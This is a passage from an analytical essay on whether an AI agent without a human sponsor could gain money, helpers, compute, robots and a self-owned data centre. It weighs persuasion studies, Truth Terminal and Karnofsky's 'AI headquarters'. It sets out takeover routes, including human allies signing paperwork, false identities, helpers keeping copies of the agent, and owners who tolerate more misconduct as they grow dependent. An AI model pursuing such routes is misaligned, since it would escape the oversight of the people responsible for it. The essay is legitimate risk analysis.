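An agent might also persuade people to help it without pay. Two large studies from 2025 measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they agreed with a statement about that issue.

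The version most heavily optimised for persuasion moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. These are large effects for political persuasion, which often has no measurable effect.

The study gives less support to the idea that an AI would find and exploit each person's weaknesses. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. Models persuaded people mainly by presenting a lot of factual claims, and the most persuasive version was less accurate, with about 30% of its claims rated as inaccurate. Extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so both an agent without a sponsor and its opponents could acquire this skill.

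Opinions about candidates in real elections can be harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the typical effect of television and online advertisements tested in earlier American elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

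In both studies, the researchers recruited people who sat through the conversation. An agent working alone would first have to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included this step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, which involved 10,417 people. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional campaigning, but that conventional methods were easier to expand. At the chatbot price, an agent could persuade 120 to 190 voters with $9,000, which is about a year's running costs for a cheap agent. Persuading a million would cost at least $48 million, even if the price per voter stayed the same.

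OpenAI's report on two influence campaigns shows that results outside an experiment can be uneven. The Record reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian operators who combined ChatGPT with older methods. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

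The Russian case is the more worrying one. The research centre employed local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. But people with money and an organisation behind them had arranged this labour, not ChatGPT, which produced documents for a plan that already had staff.

### Turning opinion into money, labour or authority

A person who agrees with an agent has not necessarily given it anything. Suppose it costs *a* to get someone to talk and *c* to run the conversation, and that a share *q* of those people give an average of *G*. The agent makes money only if

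*qG* > *a* + *c*.

If an AI system spends $1 to get each person's attention and 10 cents on inference, and the average gift is $50, more than 2.2% of the people it talks to must give something for it to make a profit. That may be possible for a popular cause, but it would be difficult for a stranger on the internet.

Models have had some success at this in simulation. In its February 2025 safety report on GPT-4.5, OpenAI described a test in which one model tried to talk another into giving it money. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of the conversations, often by asking for only a few dollars. But the money was imaginary, so the other model lost nothing by giving it away. The FBI's figures for investment scams are much stronger evidence that conversation can bring in billions. Those victims, however, thought they were making a profit, and the money went to criminals who had the means to collect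 it.

The best-known case of an AI account getting rich from its followers is still that of Truth Terminal in 2024. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, gave the chatbot an account on X, where it posted crude jokes and messages about wanting money. In July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant. In October a stranger created a meme coin named after one of its running jokes, and Truth Terminal promoted the coin. Admirers sent coins to the account's wallet, which was soon worth over $1 million. The meme coin's total value passed $1 billion in November.

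Andreessen's gift alone would have taken an agent from $10,000 to $60,000, more than two and a half doublings, without the agent selling anything. This supports the view that an agent could skip the slowest part of accumulating money if people found it interesting enough. But most of the billion dollars belonged to other people, and Truth Terminal could not have sold a large holding without pushing the price down. The coin later lost more than 90% of its value. Ayrey also ran the account and controlled the money, so the followers had in effect enriched a project with a human sponsor.

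Defenders of the sufficiency claim could reply that average effects are the wrong thing to measure, because an agent doesn't need to move everyone by ten points if a few people are willing to do a great deal for it. If one person in 100,000 would lend the agent their name and spare room, an agent whose account reached 10 million people would find a hundred helpers. The human allies in Karnofsky's argument would be helpers of this kind. Truth Terminal fits the argument quite well, since its most useful supporters found it on their own.

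Unpaid helpers are hard to keep because they can leave whenever they like and may disagree with each other about what the agent should do. A few dozen could still do a great deal to help it survive by keeping copies of its program or running it on their own computers. If the agent tried to turn them into an organisation that earns $100 million a year, it would face all the problems of managing paid staff without being able to withhold wages.

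Authority is harder to get this way because it usually belongs to an office, and somebody has to appoint the holder. In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. His government had developed the system and wanted to use it against corruption; Diella had not persuaded him to appoint it. Rama or a successor could also remove it. The appointment is an example of the voluntary handover that Bales and colleagues describe.

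Users have, however, changed a company's decision about a model they were attached to. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. They did this without GPT-4o organising them, and an agent that set out to build such a following might have more influence. But OpenAI still controlled the decision, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

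## Judging the physical and institutional limits

An agent with money, rented servers and a few human helpers still relies on power stations, chip factories and courts that it doesn't run. The strongest case that such an agent would stay weak starts from this dependence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that without human cooperation, even an AI with the full range of human mental abilities would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". José Luis Ricón's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022) collects this and many similar objections and tries to answer them.

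### Machines that other people run

Pinker took his main example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI might design a faster chip for itself in an instant, but somebody would have to manufacture it. Chip factories need huge amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and sealed rooms full of specialised equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can build. Thousands of people would have to keep working for years before the AI could run on its new chip.

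In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that people should worry less about an AI's intelligence than about its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans owe their power to technology, since their brains have hardly changed. Chapman points out in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until useful technologies began to accumulate.

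This history is a good reason to doubt that a cleverer system is automatically more powerful. But an AI with an internet connection would not have to repeat it, because the technologies already exist and many can be rented. Ricón agrees that surroundings matter. He says that an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in 17th-century London might be almost as limited. He worries about modern societies because they sell computing power to fairly anonymous customers and their members often deal with each other only through screens.

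Large organisations depend on other people too. A supermarket chain doesn't own power stations, and OpenAI became one of the world's largest users of AI chips without owning a chip factory. Suppliers serve them because they pay. To cut off an AI agent, suppliers would have to know that it was their customer and be willing to lose its money.

How much the physical limits matter therefore depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. An agent with the budget of a mid-sized firm could rent 6,000 H100-equivalents, 0.03% of the world's stock, without anyone building a factory. To match the computing power in China, it would need 15% of the stock, which other customers are already using, so it would have to wait for new chips and power stations to be built. Naam's objection is very strong against an AI that outgrows the world economy in a few weeks, but weak against one that becomes as rich as a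 large company using what the economy already provides.

### Experiments and construction take time

Kevin Kelly, another writer Ricón discusses, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that no AI could come up with working fusion in a day by reading about every past nuclear experiment, because some of the necessary knowledge has to come from new experiments. The blogger Curtis Yarvin similarly argued that rocket scientists still need test stands because no simulation always matches reality, so an AI that invented a new weapon would need somewhere to test it.

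Suppose a project needs a time *t*₁ for thinking and paperwork and a time *t*₂ for building, testing and waiting. If an AI thinks *k* times as fast as people, the project takes

*T* = *t*₁ / *k* + *t*₂.

A project that required six months of thinking and 18 months of waiting would take people two years. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would need 18 months and two days, and thinking even faster could save at most those two days.

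But better thinking can also reduce the waiting. If people would need 40 month-long experiments, and an AI chose its experiments well enough to need only ten, the work would take ten months instead of more than three years. Kelly's argument rules out a fusion reactor in a day, but not progress several times faster than ours. Ricón accepts that an AI would have to do experiments, and he expects it to raise money online, lease premises and hire people for the research. This would be much slower than Yudkowsky's emailed laboratory order but might go unnoticed until it was too late.

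Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Its developers used much the same method as AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They tested the cars, used the results to improve them, and then tested them in harder conditions. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took over two decades, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

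The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts very fast AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours of driving. It argues that self-driving cars took so long to develop because their software needed far more data than a person does, and that future systems may not need as much.

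The reply works well for learning to drive, but less well for proving that a car is safe. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. If a car has a death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, a company therefore needs

*e*^(−*rn*) < 0.05, that is, *n* > 3 / *r*.

That comes to about 240 million miles without a death, however quickly the car learned to drive. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take eight months to drive that far. Licensing offices don't ask teenagers for such evidence, because they have long experience with human drivers and courts can punish the bad ones. They lack that experience with a new AI agent, and courts can't punish it.

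Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly careful with AI in general, letting a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned.

The AI Futures Project thinks this describes only the most cautious organisations, and that the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it.

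Bold companies can also build quickly. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. It ran gas turbines there for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them. This is good evidence that a determined builder can cut construction times and run equipment before it has a permit. But xAI had billions of dollars and a famous owner, and the county knew whom to hold responsible.

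### Institutions that ask who is acting

Narayanan and Kapoor count financial controls and safety regulations among the protections against an AI that goes badly wrong. Large purchases, building permits and changes in the control of a company go through banks, officials and registries, which normally require the responsible party to be identified. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that forecasts of very powerful AI often ignore such institutional limits. They compare the AI in these forecasts to the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, because the AI is supposed to dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind.

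Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. But they object to treating such obstacles as permanent. People wrote the rules for clinical trials and can change them, so researchers should ask how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

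Kapoor and colleagues discuss how fast a whole society changes, but an agent needs only a few customers, a supplier and a bank to make money. It doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail to make much money. Reforms that shorten the wait for permits would also help any business an agent controlled. The requirement for an accountable applicant is a more serious obstacle, and reformers could easily keep it while speeding up everything else.

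Ricón argues that an AI would have plenty of ways to act because society does so much business remotely. He deliberately assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI is no more persuasive than the best human con artist, and that it cannot improve itself much. Its only advantages are speed, memory and skill at planning. He compares it to a version of Google whose employees share their thoughts, remember everything they want to and think 100 times as fast. He believes such an AI could threaten humanity, given enough time. In one of his scenarios, the AI runs a robot company through a hired chief of staff who has not met the supposed founder.

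People do work for managers they have never met, so the scenario isn't absurd. But the company depends on a false identity, which would have to go undetected for years while the business grew. Running a factory also involves more in-person visits than running a website, including visits from inspectors, insurers and suppliers' engineers. Ricón himself expects that somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory.

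A bigger problem is that Ricón's scenarios begin after the AI has copied itself across one or two data centres, so they don't show how it would get the computers. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so a version of Google that ran 100 times as fast would do the work of about 10 million people. If each worker needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that would take about 4 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $70 billion a year to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic together had fewer than 3 million at the end of 2025. Ricón hasn't shown that speed, memory and planning are enough to acquire such resources, though they might be enough to make dangerous use of them.

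He also concedes a good deal to Pinker. He writes that without nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or a fair number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage. He is unsure whether anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without people shutting them down. Human allies would use money and inventions from the AIs to buy or rent it, and would sign the paperwork. Because it would officially be human property, he thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. If the headquarters later became powerful enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

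Working through a human ally is a good reply to the institutional objection, since every permit and contract would have a real person's name on it, and officials rarely ask what the programs on a company's servers are for. But the ally would own the headquarters and could sell it or go to the police, and a court could order them to let inspectors in. The AIs would control the headquarters only as long as they could influence the ally.

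The electricity required makes it doubtful that a huge population of AIs could run in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, as Karnofsky also suggests. His 300 million copies would need 125 million H100-equivalents. If each drew roughly 1.1 kilowatts, as OpenAI's did, together they would draw about 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. All that power would turn into heat, which would be very hard to hide.

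A smaller headquarters is much more plausible. One with 6,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 7 megawatts, as much as 5,000 homes, and could run roughly 15,000 copies. Many ordinary businesses use that much power. Chips would have to be thousands of times more efficient to fit Karnofsky's whole population into a building of this size.

### How far the internet reaches machines

Robots could reduce an agent's need for human helpers. Until recently, the best robots ran on models trained specifically for robot control, but general language models overtook these in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control tests. On the five tests it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43%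 in the next three months.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The model isn't retrained, so any improvement between practice and test has to come from what it wrote down. An agent that rents its model could therefore learn the same way.

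Language models can also control real robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth version, its painting was very good. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

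Each attempt in Toloka's tests cost about $5, and the testers had to adjust for the model's slow responses. At $30 an hour, the rate for counting pigeons on RentAHuman, $5 pays for ten minutes of a person's time, so a person would often be cheaper. This may change quickly. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, in minutes and for about $12 each. But three months of progress is little to base a one-year forecast on, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

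These results show that the models have much of the skill, but a digital-only agent would still need access to a robot. In the tests on real robots, people supplied the machine, connected it to the model and set up the task. An agent could order a robot online, but somebody would have to unpack, charge and repair it, much as Andon Market's staff unpacked the shop's goods. Robots that could do this for each other would remove that need, but none of these tests comes close to showing that robots can. The AI Futures Project, which expects most obstacles to be overcome quickly, acknowledges that there are more obstacles where AI requires new robots and refitted factories.

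Machines in public places also need official permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Cruise had cars, engineers and software, but it could not carry on as before without the state's consent.

### The case of a data centre

An agent that rents all its servers can lose them whenever their owners end the lease. Owning a data centre would be safer and might also save money. Renting 6,000 H100-equivalents costs about $105 million a year, while 7 megawatts of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $5 million. If we guess that the chips cost $150 million and the building $80 million, the data centre would pay for itself in a little over two years, ignoring wages and repairs.

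The table shows what building one would involve.

| Step | What an agent can do online | Hired people | Accountable legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sites and draw up a first design | Everything | Not needed | Not needed |
| Buy the land | Search and negotiate | Survey the ground | The buyer |
| Raise the money | Write the business plan, answer questions | Not necessarily | The borrower, or a company that sells shares |
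| Get a grid connection | Prepare the application | Lay cables, install equipment | The customer, who signs and pays a deposit |
| Get building and environmental permits | Prepare plans and reports | Take measurements, attend hearings | The applicant, and often a licensed engineer |
| Order chips, transformers and cooling | Compare offers, place orders | Deliver and unload | The buyer, whom sellers may have to check under export rules |
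| Construct the building | Schedule and monitor the work | Nearly all of it | The client, who signs the building contract and arranges insurance |
| Pass inspections | Prepare the records | Show inspectors round, fix faults | The permit holder |
| Install the machines | Set up the software | Lift, connect and test them | Not needed separately |
| Run the data centre | Manage the computers, sell services | Make repairs, guard the site | The owner, who answers for taxes, debts and accidents |

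An AI agent could do useful work at each of the ten steps, but it could complete only the first without anyone else. Eight of the steps require an accountable legal person. The need to hire people is a smaller obstacle, because construction companies already supply electricians, surveyors and guards to anyone who can sign a contract and pay.

The eight steps are less of an obstacle than they look because the same owner can sign for all of them. If an agent had to pass eight independent checks, with an 80% chance at each, it would have about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of passing them all. But a real company with an honest owner might pass every check routinely. The agent's main problem is finding that owner, who would then be its sponsor.

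The agent could also take a shortcut by buying a building that already has a large power supply, or by putting its own chips in somebody else's data centre. The second option removes the need for land, a grid connection and most of the construction. It still requires a tenant who can sign the lease and technicians to install the chips, and the landlord could turn off the power if the tenant broke the lease.

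Thinking faster would help the agent most with design, paperwork and choosing suppliers. It would do little to speed up concrete work, transformer manufacturing or the utility's queue of other customers. If each expansion took 18 months and doubled the agent's computing power, growing from 6,000 H100-equivalents to China's level of 3 million would take about nine doublings, or over 13 years.

### Power that people hand over

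Many people who worry about AI would reply that it won't need to do any of this, because companies and governments will give it what it needs. Karnofsky expects by default that people will make AIs numerous and powerful because doing so is profitable, and will let them take part in business decisions and perhaps operate robots, cars and military aircraft. A participant in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly predicts that intelligent systems will gain more and more direct control over the physical world if they are "given the opportunity to do so".

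The AI Futures Project expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument about cautious organisations does not cover the armed forces.

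This prediction is plausible, but it describes another voluntary handover, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that internet access alone is enough. If a company puts an AI in charge of a factory, the AI has *delegated power*, which comes from the company's property and legal standing. The AI would have *acquired power* if it had gained control of the factory without its owners choosing to hand it over. A useful test is whether the AI would lose the power if the people who granted it tried to take it back.

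Delegated power usually has limits, and staff obey a chief executive only in what they and the law accept as part of the job. In an early online discussion, a critic questioned whether an AI chief executive would really control a corporation, arguing that it could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas.

Those limits could weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, that person may end up approving things without checking them, or the company may lose out to a less careful competitor. They recommend other safeguards, such as monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shutdowns, and they expect companies to use them because a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. But if a company has let its AI run everything for years and nobody else knows how, its owners can still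 switch the AI off, but they will do so only if they expect leaving it on to be worse for them than losing the business, so they will tolerate more misconduct as they come to depend on it more.

Delegated power could therefore become permanent in practice, and this may be a more likely danger than an agent that grows rich on its own. It also calls for different precautions, because identity checks at banks and cloud companies would not help against an AI that already has access to its owner's accounts. Limits on what companies and armies let their AI systems do might help.

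Delegation could also make the original claim more plausible in future. Once companies have put robots, vehicles and factories online for their own AI systems to run, other agents might be able to hire those machines or break into them. In 2026, an agent without a sponsor still had to find a person to move a box. If companies rented out capable robots by the hour, as they now rent out servers, the agent could book one instead, unless the rental company checked who was renting.
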